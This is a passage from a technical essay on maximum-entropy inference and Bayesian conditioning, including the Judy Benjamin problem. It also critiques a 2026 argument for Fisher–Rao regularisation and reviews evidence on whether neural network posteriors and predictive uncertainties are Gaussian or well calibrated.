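Each row is correct in a different situation. Suppose a large batch of rolled fair dice averages 3.5, and we pick one and find that it shows an odd number. The first row then gives the right probabilities. If every die in the batch shows an odd number and the batch still averages 3.5, the second row is right, because odd faces average 3 on a fair die, so the batch must have an unusual number of fives. The learner cannot tell from the phrase "expected value 3.5" which situation applies.

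The two methods agree exactly when conditioning leaves the expected value unchanged. Both beliefs have the form exp(λx) over the remaining faces, and a larger λ always gives a larger mean, so beliefs with the same mean are identical. For example, learning that the roll was a one or a six leaves the mean at 3.5. Most facts change the mean, and for some of them the second method has no answer. Suppose a robot's belief about its position has a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of half a metre, and the robot then learns that it is past the 3-metre mark. Conditioning raises the mean to 3.4 metres and lowers the standard deviation to 0.3. The second method requires the original mean and standard deviation, which no belief confined to positions beyond 3 metres can have.

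Caticha's way out is to use the learner's current belief q as the reference measure and to impose only the new fact. If the new fact is that an event A has happened, any belief p that gives probability one to A satisfies

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q conditioned on A) − ln q(A)

The last term does not depend on p, so the relative entropy is smallest when p is q conditioned on A. Conditioning is then a special case of minimising relative entropy, and the conflict disappears. However, the order of the updates now matters. A learner who imposes the expected value of 3.5 first and then learns that the roll is odd assigns probability one third to each of 1, 3 and 5, while a learner who takes these steps in the opposite order assigns them .216, .318 and .466. The modeller has to decide whether the old constraint still holds after the new fact arrives, and for a moving robot with a stream of readings, it usually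 does not.

### Friedman and Shimony's objection

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised an earlier objection in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971). They asked what happens if we treat the maximum-entropy belief for a given expected value r as an ordinary conditional probability, the one a learner would adopt on finding out that the expected value is r.

By the rules of probability, a learner's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it might adopt on learning r, weighted by how probable each r is. With no constraints, the learner's current belief about the three-sided die gives a two a probability of one third. But the maximum-entropy probability of a two is

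1/(1 + e^λ + e^−λ)

which is one third when λ = 0 and less than one third otherwise. An average of these probabilities can be one third only if the learner is certain that λ = 0, which means that it is certain that r = 2. The learner began with no information about the die and ended up sure of its expected value. If the learner instead considers every r from 1 to 3 equally probable, the average probability of a two is 0.24, which contradicts the one third it started with.

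The same argument applies to the combined probability of a three and a four on the six-sided die. Caticha also describes a physics version, in which a scientist who knows nothing about an object must be certain that it is infinitely hot.

*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) quotes Jaynes's 1979 reply that a statement about an expected value is not about an event, so "it cannot be used as a conditioning statement in Bayes' theorem". The average of a set of rolls is an event, but in a larger space that contains all possible sequences of rolls. By the conditional limit theorem, conditioning on the average in that space agrees with maximum entropy for a long run of rolls. Jaynes's reply blocks the first step of Friedman and Shimony's argument, although conditioning and maximum entropy disagree for a loaded die.

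Caticha's reply is more useful to people who build models because it distinguishes knowing whether an expected value is relevant to the problem from knowing its numerical value.

| | Value known | Value unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to be relevant** | Impose the constraint | Use the exponential family and estimate the multiplier from data |
| **Not known to be relevant** | Impose it, but don't rely on the predictions | Impose nothing |

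A learner who knows nothing about the die belongs in the bottom right corner and should give each face one third. Averaging over r, as in the 0.24 calculation, belongs in the top right corner, because it assumes that the average number of spots is the quantity that matters. Caticha shows that this assumption affects the result by renumbering the faces 2, 3 and 1, after which the same procedure reduces the probability of a different face.

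This reply answers the paradox, but it also means accepting that choosing which quantity to average is a claim about the world, even for a learner who leaves the value open. In thermal equilibrium, physics justifies that claim. A learner who has only a list of measurements has no basis for choosing one average over another, and Caticha concludes that the method then gives no answer, except possibly when the learner wants to predict the averaged quantity itself. A programmer who fits a Gaussian to sensor readings is in the top right corner at best, and needs a reason to treat the mean and variance as the relevant facts.

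### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a related problem in 1981. Judy Benjamin is a soldier who has landed in unfamiliar territory. Half of it is Red and half is Blue, and each half contains a Headquarters area and a Second Company area of equal size. She gives each of the four areas a probability of one quarter. Then she learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in its Headquarters area.

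The message is about Red territory only, so it seems that her probability of being in Blue should stay at 0.5. To find the answer that minimises relative entropy, let ρ be her new probability of being in Red. The relative entropy of the new belief from the old one is

ρ ln(2ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln(2(1 − ρ)) + 0.131ρ

The first two terms measure how far she moves from an even split between Red and Blue. The last measures the uneven split within Red, weighted by ρ. She can reduce this term by giving less probability to Red, and the total is smallest at ρ = 0.467, so her probability of being in Blue rises to 0.533.

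Odds of three to one in the other direction, in favour of the Second Company area, would also have raised the probability of Blue to 0.533, and any odds other than even raise it. If Judy knows that a message of this kind is coming, and does not expect even odds, she can predict that she will soon think Blue more likely than she does now. A learner that conditions on what it hears can't predict such a rise, because its current probability is the average of its possible later ones. Friedman and Shimony found the same difficulty in a different setting.

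The answer of 0.533 seems less absurd when compared with the extreme case, in which the message rules out Red's Second Company area completely. Three equally probable areas then remain, two of them Blue, so conditioning and minimum relative entropy both give Blue a probability of 2/3. The 0.533 answer lies between this and the prior probability of 1/2.

Even the 2/3 probability for Blue depends on how the radio operator chooses the message. Suppose the operator knows where Judy is and always names a Red area that she is not in, choosing at random if she is in Blue. The operator is then twice as likely to name the Second Company area if she is in Red's Headquarters area as if she is in Blue, so the probability of Blue stays at 0.5.

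The three-to-one message has the same ambiguity. Suppose that thousands of soldiers landed at random and the message reports that exactly three quarters of those in Red ended up in its Headquarters area. This split is unlikely, but less so if fewer soldiers landed in Red, so conditioning on the report gives each soldier a probability of about 0.533 of being in Blue. If the message instead describes the wind over Red territory, which has no connection with how many soldiers land there, the probability of Blue should stay at 0.5. Minimising relative entropy gives about 0.533 in both cases.

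Changing the measure of distance changes the answer too. Neapolitan and Jiang cite a 1982 paper by Diaconis and Zabell, which found several reasonable measures for updating a belief and no natural way to choose between them. If Judy minimises the relative entropy of her old belief from her new one, instead of the other way round, Blue stays at 0.5. But this rule fails when a message rules out an area completely, because the relative entropy is then infinite for every permitted belief. Neither direction is right for every message, so a system that receives such messages needs a model of where they come from.

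### Putting the constraint into the prior

Foley and Scharfenaker accept that Bayes's theorem should come first, and look for a place in it for maximum entropy. They distinguish two kinds of information. Observations, such as the faces that came up, enter through the probability of the data. Theoretical or experimental knowledge of an expected value restricts which distributions are plausible before any observation, so it belongs in the prior. The learner therefore has a belief over candidate distributions q, and after N observations with frequencies p, the probability of each candidate is proportional to

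exp[−D(q‖p\*)] × exp[−N D(p‖q)]

Here p\* is the maximum-entropy distribution under the constraint. The first factor favours candidates close to p\*, and the second favours candidates close to the data.

This formulation deals with several of the earlier problems. The sample size appears explicitly, so two rolls count for less than 20,000. If the learner does not know the value of the constraint, that value becomes another unknown with its own prior. Foley and Scharfenaker's main example is the distribution of profit rates among firms. Economic theory suggests that capital flows into profitable sectors and lowers their profits. The theory constrains an average that describes this feedback. In Caticha's terms, this average is a relevant quantity whose value is unknown, and Foley and Scharfenaker estimate it from the firms' balance sheets.

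But the formula gives maximum entropy much less influence than Jaynes did. The factor exp[−D(q‖p\*)] has the weight of a single observation. For a die with no constraint, it makes a fair die only six times as plausible before any rolls as one that always lands on the same face, and a handful of rolls can outweigh that. Foley and Scharfenaker can replace all the candidates with p\* alone only when the prior has a sharp peak there, which they identify with a system close to statistical equilibrium. Porta Mana's large L would produce such a peak for a die, but only for a learner with strong prior beliefs about dice. In a gas, the number of molecules is so large that nearly every arrangement with the right energy is close to the maximum-entropy distribution. A few averages can replace the data on a sensor's errors or a network's weights only if some comparable mechanism applies there.

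## A 2026 argument from maximum-entropy beliefs to Fisher–Rao regularisation

In two papers from January 2026, Caraffa assumes that a few averages can represent everything a learner knows, and argues from this for training models with Fisher–Rao regularisation.

*Regularisation*, which keeps a model from fitting noise, usually works by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The most common penalty, weight decay, is a constant times the sum of the squared weights, which is their squared distance from a reference point, zero. Adding it makes the weights smaller and the fit to the training data slightly worse. Caraffa argues that the right distance is the Fisher–Rao distance between the learner's belief and a reference belief.

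### The distance between two beliefs

Suppose a small change in a belief changes the log probability of each possibility x by d ln p(x). The squared length of that step in the *Fisher–Rao metric* is the average of (d ln p)² under the belief. To measure the *Fisher–Rao distance* between two beliefs that are far apart, we add up the small steps along the shortest path between them. For a Gaussian with mean μ and precision τ, or standard deviation σ, the squared length of a small step is

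ds² = τ dμ² + dτ²/(2τ²) = (dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ²

Shifting the mean by one centimetre is a Fisher–Rao step of 0.02 if the robot's belief has a standard deviation of half a metre, and 0.1 if it has a standard deviation of ten centimetres. The step is larger for the narrower belief because the shift can be detected with fewer observations.

Costa, Santos and Strapasson (2012), in *Fisher information distance*, derive an exact formula for the distance between two Gaussians. The geometry is hyperbolic, with a constant curvature of −1/2. (In the longer January paper, *Dissipative Learning*, Caraffa gives −1, the value for the standard hyperbolic plane, which lacks the factor of two.)

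For a von Mises belief with mean direction μ, concentration κ and mean resultant length R, the formula is

ds² = κR dμ² + (1 − R² − R/κ) dκ²

When κ is large, this is close to the Gaussian formula with κ in place of the precision. A robot with κ = 4 that has to reverse its estimated heading can rotate its belief through 180° with κ fixed, a path of length 5.84. A shorter path, of length 3.46, lowers κ to zero and then raises it again in the opposite direction. On a line, however, the distance to a completely flat belief is infinite.

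### The assumptions and the theorem

Caraffa makes three assumptions:

- *Coordinate-free measure.* The measure of information must not depend on the choice of parameters. A minimum energy cost should not change because someone records the variance instead of the precision.
- *Maximum-entropy beliefs.* The learner's belief states are maximum-entropy distributions under known constraints.
- *Infinitely slow change.* The best processes are *quasi-static*, which means that the system changes so slowly that it is always in equilibrium.

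The theorem is that thermodynamically optimal regularisation then minimises the squared Fisher–Rao distance to the reference belief. The proof has four steps. Requiring coordinate independence gives the Fisher–Rao metric, and maximum entropy gives the families of beliefs to which the metric applies. Under infinitely slow change, the information erased along a path is proportional to the path's length, so the shortest path erases the least. Finally, Landauer's principle, which sets a lower limit on the heat produced by erasing information, converts the amount erased into energy.

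### Why the Fisher–Rao metric

The uniqueness of the metric comes from a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov, which needs a stronger condition than the assumption as Caraffa words it. We can express any metric in any parameters by adjusting its formula. Nielsen's *Approximation and bounding techniques for the Fisher-Rao distances between parametric statistical models* (2024) shows how the Euclidean metric transforms in this way. Chentsov's condition is that distances also stay the same under *sufficient statistics*, which are summaries of an observation that keep everything relevant to telling the beliefs apart.

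The robot's corridor shows what the condition means. For beliefs over a list of possibilities, the distance is

2 arccos Σ √(p(x) q(x))

The Fisher–Rao distance between equal probabilities on eight cells and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on cells 2, 3 and 4 is 1.94. Merging the other five cells into one "elsewhere" cell loses no information and leaves the distance at 1.94, because the narrower belief gives all five zero probability and the wider one gives them equal probabilities. Merging the cells into two halves of the corridor loses information and reduces the distance to 1.57. Nielsen proves that a summary never increases the distance.

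Chentsov proved the theorem for finite sets of outcomes, and *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) generalises it. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) proves that the Fisher–Rao metric on exponential families is the only one, up to scale, that is unaffected by the family's own sufficient statistics and by pooling independent observations.

Caraffa's choice of metric is therefore sound if "coordinate-free" includes Chentsov's condition. This condition is natural for a measure of information, but it is less obvious that the energy needed to change one distribution into another should obey it, because sufficient statistics only concern telling distributions apart.

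### What the maximum-entropy assumption adds

The maximum-entropy assumption plays no part in Chentsov's theorem, but it determines which beliefs a path may pass through, and this has a large effect on the distance. The table shows three distances between a Gaussian with mean 0 and one with mean 10, both with variance 1.

| Beliefs allowed on the way | Distance | Belief at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
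| Gaussians of variance 1 | 10 | Mean 5, standard deviation 1 |
| Gaussians of any variance | 5.59 | Mean 5, standard deviation 3.67 |
| Any distribution | 3.14 | Half the probability near 0, half near 10 |

The path through Gaussians of any variance is shorter because it widens the belief first, and shifting the mean of a wide belief adds less to the path's length. If beliefs can take any form, the shortest path gradually takes probability from one bell curve and adds it to the other. The belief halfway along this path resembles that of a robot that has seen one of two identical doors. The maximum-entropy assumption excludes such a belief.

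It is unclear from Caraffa's wording which of the first two rows applies. If "known constraints" means the learner knows the variance is 1, a halfway belief with a standard deviation of 3.67 contradicts what it knows, and the squared distance is 100. If the learner is also revising the variance, the squared distance is 31.2.

The coordinate-free and maximum-entropy assumptions also conflict. Caraffa does not state a reference measure, and without one the family of maximum-entropy beliefs depends on the coordinate used for the unknown, as it did for the scale of a sensor's errors. Fisher–Rao distances within each family are coordinate-free, but that does not remove this dependence. Specifying a reference measure would, but it would be a fourth assumption that needs its own justification.

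### Length and erased information

Caraffa takes the information erased along a path to be proportional to its Fisher–Rao length. But the relative entropy between two nearby beliefs is approximately *half the squared* distance between them, as Caraffa also notes. A squared quantity behaves very differently when we divide a path into small steps. For Gaussians of variance 1, the approximation is exact:

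| Equal steps from mean 0 to mean 10 | Total length | Total relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 |

As the change becomes infinitely slow, the total relative entropy tends to zero while the length stays at 10. The belief's entropy stays constant along this path because it depends only on the variance. "Information erased" could therefore mean 50 nats or zero, depending on the definition, and neither equals the length of 10.

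When only a Gaussian's standard deviation changes, the Fisher–Rao path length is proportional to the change in entropy. Widening the Gaussian tenfold adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to its entropy, and the path length is √2 times that, or 3.26. Caraffa's claim is therefore right for a learner that becomes less certain without changing its best estimate, but not for one that changes its estimate.

Even if length did measure erased information, the penalty would not have to be the *squared* distance. In *Dissipative Learning*, Caraffa calls the square "the natural choice", by analogy with flat space. The distance itself and its fourth power have the same shortest paths, but they would give different results in training. For example, weak evidence would not move the belief from the reference at all if the penalty were the distance, but would move it a little if the penalty were the squared distance.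 The proof therefore does not show that the penalty is unique.

Caraffa's explicit formula for the penalty isn't the squared distance either, except between nearby beliefs. When the precision changes from 1 to 100 and the mean stays fixed, the formula gives 49.0, while the squared distance is 10.6.

### The energy bound

Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information produces heat of at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Since a bit is ln 2 nats, the minimum is kT per nat. The energy bound in the theorem is

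minimum energy = kT ln 2 × D(q‖q\*)

where q is the learner's belief and q\* is the reference. This is correct if the relative entropy D is in bits. But Caraffa's other formulas use natural logarithms, which give nats, and the bound is then about 31 per cent too low. The mix-up appears in the earlier paper *BEDS*, where Caraffa states a lemma with kT ln 2 per nat and proves it with kT per nat. The robot's laser reading, which reduced its entropy by 0.99 nats, would cost at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules by the lemma and 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ by its proof.

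There is a larger inconsistency in what the learner uses energy for. In *BEDS*, an observation requires energy because it reduces the belief's entropy. In the January papers, regularisation requires energy because it moves a sharp belief back towards a broad one, which raises the entropy. Caraffa uses Landauer's principle to justify both claims without explaining how they are compatible.

*BEDS* also gives a bound on the power needed to keep a belief sharp while the learner forgets. One version of the bound does not depend on precision, but Caraffa also says that halving the uncertainty takes four times the power. Each version is right for a different kind of forgetting. If the variance grows by a fixed percentage per second, as *BEDS* assumes, the learner loses the same number of nats of information per second at any precision. If the variance grows by a fixed amount per second, as it does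 for a robot that drifts at random, a sharper belief loses information faster, and halving the standard deviation quadruples the power needed.

### What physicists know about slow change

Caraffa's theorem resembles a well-established result in physics. When a small system is in equilibrium with its surroundings, the probabilities of its states form an exponential family, whose multipliers depend on settings such as temperature and pressure. *Thermodynamic length* is the Fisher–Rao length of a path through those settings.

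Crooks (2007), in *Measuring thermodynamic length*, considers an experimenter who changes the settings in N small steps, lets the system settle after each one, and then returns the same way. For large N, the round trip produces entropy of at least the squared length divided by N. For a path of length 10, that is at least 0.1 nats with 1,000 steps and 0.01 nats with 10,000. *Complexity and efficiency of minimum entropy production probability paths* (2021) describes a similar bound for continuous change, equal to the squared length times the system's relaxation time, divided by the duration, and contrasts it with the ideal reversible bound of zero.

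In the infinitely slow limit, no path between equilibrium states produces excess entropy, so a shortest path has no advantage over a detour. Assuming infinitely slow change therefore removes the difference between paths that Caraffa's argument needs.

The argument would be stronger if it assumed slow change over a finite time. The minimum entropy produced would then be proportional to the squared path length, which would give a reason for the square in the penalty. According to *Thermodynamic control* (2020), a process with a given average lag behind equilibrium wastes least when it follows a shortest path at constant speed.

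This repair has a difficulty too, because different properties of a system can settle at different speeds. *Thermodynamic length in open quantum systems* (2018) describes a metric that multiplies each entry of the Fisher information matrix by a settling time. A microscopic bead in water, held by a laser trap, shows how much this can matter. The bead's position has a Gaussian distribution, which is wider when the trap is weaker. Its mean takes a time proportional to σ² to settle, and its variance takes half as long. Multiplying the terms of the Fisher–Rao formula by these times gives, apart from a constant,

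ds² = dμ² + dσ²

This is ordinary flat geometry. Dragging the bead in a straight line at constant speed, without loosening the trap, uses the least energy because friction with the water depends on the bead's speed and not on how tightly the trap holds it. The shortest Fisher–Rao path would loosen the trap on the way and waste energy. Flat distance of this kind measures how far probability has to move, which is the idea behind optimal transport. In *Dissipative Learning*, Caraffa describes the theory as closely related to geometries that combine transport with Fisher–Rao distance, but treats optimal transport itself only as a limiting case.

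The bead's Gaussian describes the scatter of a physical object, but a robot usually stores its belief about its position as two numbers, which do not scatter. Overwriting a mean and a precision stored in 32 bits each erases at most 64 bits, whether the belief is wide or narrow. The distance between the old and new beliefs therefore doesn't determine the minimum energy the update must dissipate. In *Dissipative Learning*, Caraffa excludes hardware energy from the theory's scope and estimates Landauer's minimum for one training step of an image model with 300 million parameters at a negligible 10⁻¹² joules or so.

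### Is weight decay arbitrarily bad?

Caraffa argues that Euclidean penalties such as weight decay can be arbitrarily far from optimal, because for Gaussian beliefs with a fixed variance σ², the squared Euclidean distance is σ² times the squared Fisher–Rao distance, and σ² can be any positive number.

But at a fixed variance σ², every Euclidean penalty is a Fisher–Rao penalty with a different coefficient, and programmers tune that coefficient anyway. The two penalties have the same minimum and the same shortest paths, so the ratio doesn't show that either is worse.

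The penalties do differ when some parameters are better known than others. Suppose a learner's beliefs about two weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. Weight decay penalises moving either mean by 1 equally, but the Fisher–Rao penalty is 10,000 times as large for the better-known weight. This is a good reason to weight the penalty by precision, and in *Dissipative Learning* Caraffa says that Euclidean penalties are at their greatest disadvantage in such cases. But the reason is statistical, because a learner should be slower to change the beliefs it is more certain of even if erasing information took no energy.

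Applying the penalty to a neural network also requires choosing which distributions to compare. The theorem is about beliefs, but in *Dissipative Learning* Caraffa writes the penalty as a distance between two sets of weights and says it depends only on the function the network computes. A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 4 as with weights of 2 and 2, so the distance between the output distributions is zero. But two beliefs about the weights, centred on those pairs and with variance 1 for each weight, are 2.24 apart. The theorem does not determine which of these distances training should penalise.

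### Predictions and stated limits

Caraffa makes three predictions and proposes testing them by training identical models with each kind of penalty and comparing their information divergence, energy use and performance on new data. The papers report no experimental results.

The first prediction is that Fisher–Rao regularisation is at least as efficient as Euclidean regularisation. Caraffa defines efficiency as the minimum energy needed to erase the information, by Landauer's principle, divided by the energy actually used. On present computers, nearly all the energy goes on hardware overheads, so if Fisher–Rao regularisation erases the least information, as the theorem claims, it would score lower.

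Caraffa also predicts that the advantage of Fisher–Rao penalties will grow as the precision varies more between parameters. This prediction is the most promising of the three, because researchers could test it by checking performance on new data, without measuring energy.

The third prediction is that a "crystallisation index", the precision τ times the concentration κ, warns of overfitting and of collapse, where a network gives every input the same description. In *Dissipative Learning*, Caraffa treats values well below 1 as fluid and values well above 1 as rigid. But the index depends on the unit of measurement, because precision does. A robot whose position has a standard deviation of half a metre, with κ = 4, has an index of 16 if it measures position in metres and 0.0016 if it measures in centimetres. The index therefore violates the coordinate-free assumption, and its threshold of 1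 is meaningless unless a unit is specified.

Caraffa acknowledges limits to the theory. Real training is far from infinitely slow, and Caraffa estimates that the random noise in training exceeds thermal noise by a factor of about 10¹⁰. The exact Fisher information matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute for a modern language model, so Caraffa suggests approximations such as keeping only the diagonal.

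Caraffa concedes that deep networks may not have maximum-entropy beliefs. This matters for the penalty because the Fisher–Rao distance depends on which beliefs the theory allows. If beliefs are unrestricted, the distance cannot exceed π. Two Gaussians of equal variance whose means are four standard deviations apart already have a distance of 2.87, so moving them further apart adds little to the penalty. The penalty would therefore barely pull a learner back once its belief had drifted far from the reference.

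## What distributions trained networks actually hold

Researchers can measure whether networks hold maximum-entropy beliefs. For a tiny network, they can calculate the exact belief that conditioning gives and compare it with a Gaussian. For a larger one, they can compare the network's predicted uncertainty with actual outcomes, or look for a belief in its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The results differ greatly between weights, predictions, hidden states and features.

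### Beliefs about weights

Ordinary training gives a network one value for each weight, not a distribution over them. In a *Bayesian neural network*, the programmer chooses a prior distribution over the weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each, and conditioning on the training data turns it into a *posterior*, the belief after learning. The prior is a maximum-entropy distribution because the programmer picked one, but the posterior may not be.

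Symmetry is one reason a single Gaussian may describe the posterior over a network's weights poorly. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses a network with one input, two tanh hidden units and one output. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of all of one unit's weights, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Each good setting of the weights therefore has 2 × 2² = 8 equivalent versions, and the posterior can have a peak at each. With 100 hidden units there would be about 10¹⁸⁸ versions. Because they all compute the same function, a belief that covers only one of them predicts just as well, but stretching a single Gaussian over several does harm.

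The method in this paper puts a separate Gaussian at each peak of the posterior and adds them up. On test problems with up to seven unknowns and two or four peaks, 1,000 samples from this sum became almost as useful as 1,000 samples from the exact posterior as the data grew, and the shortfall shrank in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Samples from the prior became steadily less useful, and in a problem with two unknowns, 100,000 of them were eventually little more useful than a single sample from the exact posterior.

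Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, drew 10 million posterior samples for a network with few spare units and for one with many, and found the second posterior much less broken up. Their simplest example shows how a posterior can be broken up. A network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the data show that the product of the weights, the slope, is 1. Weights of 1 and 1 fit, as do 2 and ½, or −1 and −1, so when the prior is not too strong, the posterior lies along two separate curved ridges. The posterior mean of both weights is zero, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

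If the network has 100 such pairs and adds up their products, many more combinations of weights give a slope of 1, and each weight's posterior is almost identical to its Gaussian prior. Kobialka and colleagues call this "prior conformity". The covariance between the two weights in a pair is the slope divided by the number of pairs, here 0.01.

The posterior of each individual weight is nearly Gaussian, but the joint posterior is not. For example, suppose a network has 200 weights with a prior variance of 1, and the data fix its slope at 1 to within 0.01. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same means, variances and covariances as the posterior is a Gaussian, and it implies a slope of 1 with a standard deviation of about 10. Its entropy is only about 6 nats higher than the posterior's, but those 6 nats account for nearly everything the network learned from the data.

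The same paper derives a non-Gaussian distribution for networks built from *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose the task needs one hidden unit and the network has two copies of it. If the unit has one input, every way of dividing its output between the copies is equally likely. If it has 99 inputs, each copy's share is about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

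### How the Gaussian approximations compare

Programmers who want a Gaussian belief about weights seldom compute the one with the posterior's mean and covariance. The two common methods give different Gaussians.

*Variational inference* searches for the Gaussian q with the smallest relative entropy D(q‖posterior). Matching the mean and covariance instead minimises D(posterior‖q), and the difference matters when the posterior has several peaks. For the earlier belief with two narrow peaks at −1 and +1, D(q‖posterior) is 0.69 nats for a Gaussian that sits on one peak and ignores the other, and 18 nats for the wide Gaussian with the right mean and variance. Variational inference therefore tends to settle on one peak, a failure that *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes as common. Most versions also treat the weights as independent. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior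 Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this rules out correlations as well as non-Gaussian shapes. In the example with 100 pairs, the correlations give the slope its mean of 1.

The *Laplace approximation* trains the network normally and then centres a Gaussian on the trained weights, with a covariance that depends on how sharply the posterior curves there. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that this can cause severe underfitting, where networks drawn from the Gaussian fit even the training data badly.

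In the two-weight network, the best weights are almost exactly 1 and 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the slope at first, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction, with a standard deviation of 0.71. But the ridge of weights that fit the data curves, while the Gaussian extends in a straight line. It therefore includes weights such as 1.5 and 0.5, which give a slope of 0.75. Over the whole Gaussian, the slope has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35, although the data fixed it at 1 to within 0.01.

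The usual remedy, the *linearised* Laplace approximation, also replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, which here means replacing w₁w₂ with w₁ + w₂ − 1. The same Gaussian then gives the correct slope, 1 ± 0.01. It still describes the belief about the weights poorly, but its errors no longer affect the predictions.

Researchers measure the error of such approximations in larger networks by comparing them with long runs of a sampling method whose samples follow the exact posterior in the limit. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cites such runs from 2021 and reports that approximations that need less compute often differ substantially from them. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports a sampler that starts several runs from different trained networks and is up to ten times as fast as earlier samplers.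 According to *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), starting from several networks is an effective way to sample a posterior with many peaks. These methods store a collection of weight settings and do not assume any family of distributions.

### When several peaks reach the predictions

Peaks that come from swapping units don't affect predictions, but other peaks can. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) calculates the exact predictive distribution for networks with one hidden layer, where the weights into that layer can take only 200,000 randomly chosen settings. For each setting, the remaining weights enter the output linearly, so a Gaussian prior on them and Gaussian noise give an exactly Gaussian prediction. The full prediction is the average of these Gaussians, each weighted by how well its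 setting explains the training data.

The averaged prediction often had several peaks. With 10 inputs, up to 98 per cent of the settings had a weight above one in a million. With more inputs and about as many training examples as hidden units, often only one setting mattered and the prediction had a single peak.

That last result could mean that the random settings missed other good ones. Fisher and Marzouk therefore constructed 1,000 settings that all explain the training data equally well. These also gave predictions with several peaks, including when there were as many examples as hidden units. The spread of the predictions did not shrink when the network and the data grew in proportion, so the large-sample argument for a narrow Gaussian belief does not apply to networks that grow with their data.

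Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a prior allowing every setting might fill in the gaps between the peaks and leave one broad hump. They add that, even then, an approximation built around one good setting would understate the uncertainty.

### Checking the intervals a network states

Most networks that give an uncertainty with a numerical prediction predict it directly, without a probability distribution over their weights. The last layer, or *prediction head*, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each input, and training minimises the log-loss of the Gaussian they define. This pushes the predicted variance towards the average squared error on similar inputs, so training applies the usual maximum-entropy rule of setting a constrained average to its observed value.

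Anyone with held-out data can test such a head by counting how many outcomes fall inside its predicted intervals. If the predicted distributions are correct, about 90 per cent of outcomes fall within 1.645 predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean, and about 50 per cent fall within 0.674. The share of outcomes that falls inside an interval is the interval's *coverage*.

Suppose that a network predicts a robot's laser readings, and that its means and variances are exactly right but the errors follow a Student-t with ν = 5. The stated and actual coverage are then:

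| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Readings outside, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.6% | 4,240 (stated: 5,000) |
| 90% | 91.3% | 870 (stated: 1,000) |
| 99% | 97.9% | 210 (stated: 100) |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 40 (stated: 1) |

An engineer who checks only the 90 per cent interval on 1,000 readings would find about 913 inside. The expected number is 900, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so the head passes. The 50 per cent interval would contain about 576 readings instead of 500, nearly five standard deviations too many. An excess of outcomes both near the middle and far out indicates heavy tails. If the stated standard deviation were too small, every interval would contain too few readings.

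A head's intervals can also have the right coverage at every level when averaged over all readings, yet the wrong coverage in every condition. Suppose half the readings come from an empty corridor, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half from a crowded one, where it is 1.32. A head that always predicts a standard deviation of 1 has the right average variance, and its 90 per cent intervals contain 89.3 per cent of all readings. But they contain 99.9 per cent of the readings in the empty corridor and only 79 per cent in the crowded one. Coverage therefore has to be measured separately for each condition that matters.

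The fix for a failed check depends on how the head failed. For heavy tails, the head can output the centre, scale and ν of a Student-t. If outcomes fall into separate groups, as when a robot might be at either of two doors, it can output a *mixture* of several Gaussians, each with a weight. Mixtures need care in training because a component that shrinks onto a single training example can drive the log-loss down without limit.

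A third option is to assume no shape for the distribution and predict *quantiles*, such as the value that the outcome will exceed one time in ten. For this quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome is above the estimate, and 0.1 for each unit below. Raising the estimate by a small amount *d* lowers the expected loss by 0.9*d* times the probability that the outcome is above the estimate, and raises the loss by 0.1*d* times the probability that the outcome is below. The two effects balance when the probability of being above is 10 per cent.

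An engineer can also keep the Gaussian head and correct its intervals afterwards, by dividing each held-out error by the predicted standard deviation and finding the multiple that 99 per cent of the errors stay within. For the Student-t errors this multiple is 3.12, compared with 2.58 for a Gaussian. The correction holds only while new readings resemble the held-out ones, and it gives every input the same multiple, so it would not help in the two corridors.

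### Stated uncertainty about directions

For directions, the corresponding head outputs a concentration. Fu and colleagues' SphUnc, which predicts how groups of people behave, represents each person by a von Mises–Fisher belief over 128-dimensional unit vectors. It combines the entropy of that belief with a separate estimate of noise in the data.

Fu and colleagues sorted the system's predicted labels into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For example, if 75 per cent of the predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right, the gap for that bin is 0.05. The table gives this average, the *expected calibration error*, for a dataset of friendship networks and one of rumours on Twitter.

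| Version | Friendship networks | Rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Best earlier model | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| Without the training term for calibration | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Without the von Mises–Fisher uncertainty | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| With ordinary features instead of directions | 0.071 | 0.065 |

The full system is clearly better calibrated than its rivals, and representing people by directions helps. But the von Mises–Fisher uncertainty matters about as much as the training term, which penalises any mismatch between the predicted uncertainty and a measure of actual error, such as the squared error on held-out periods. Without this term, the system is no better calibrated than the earlier model.

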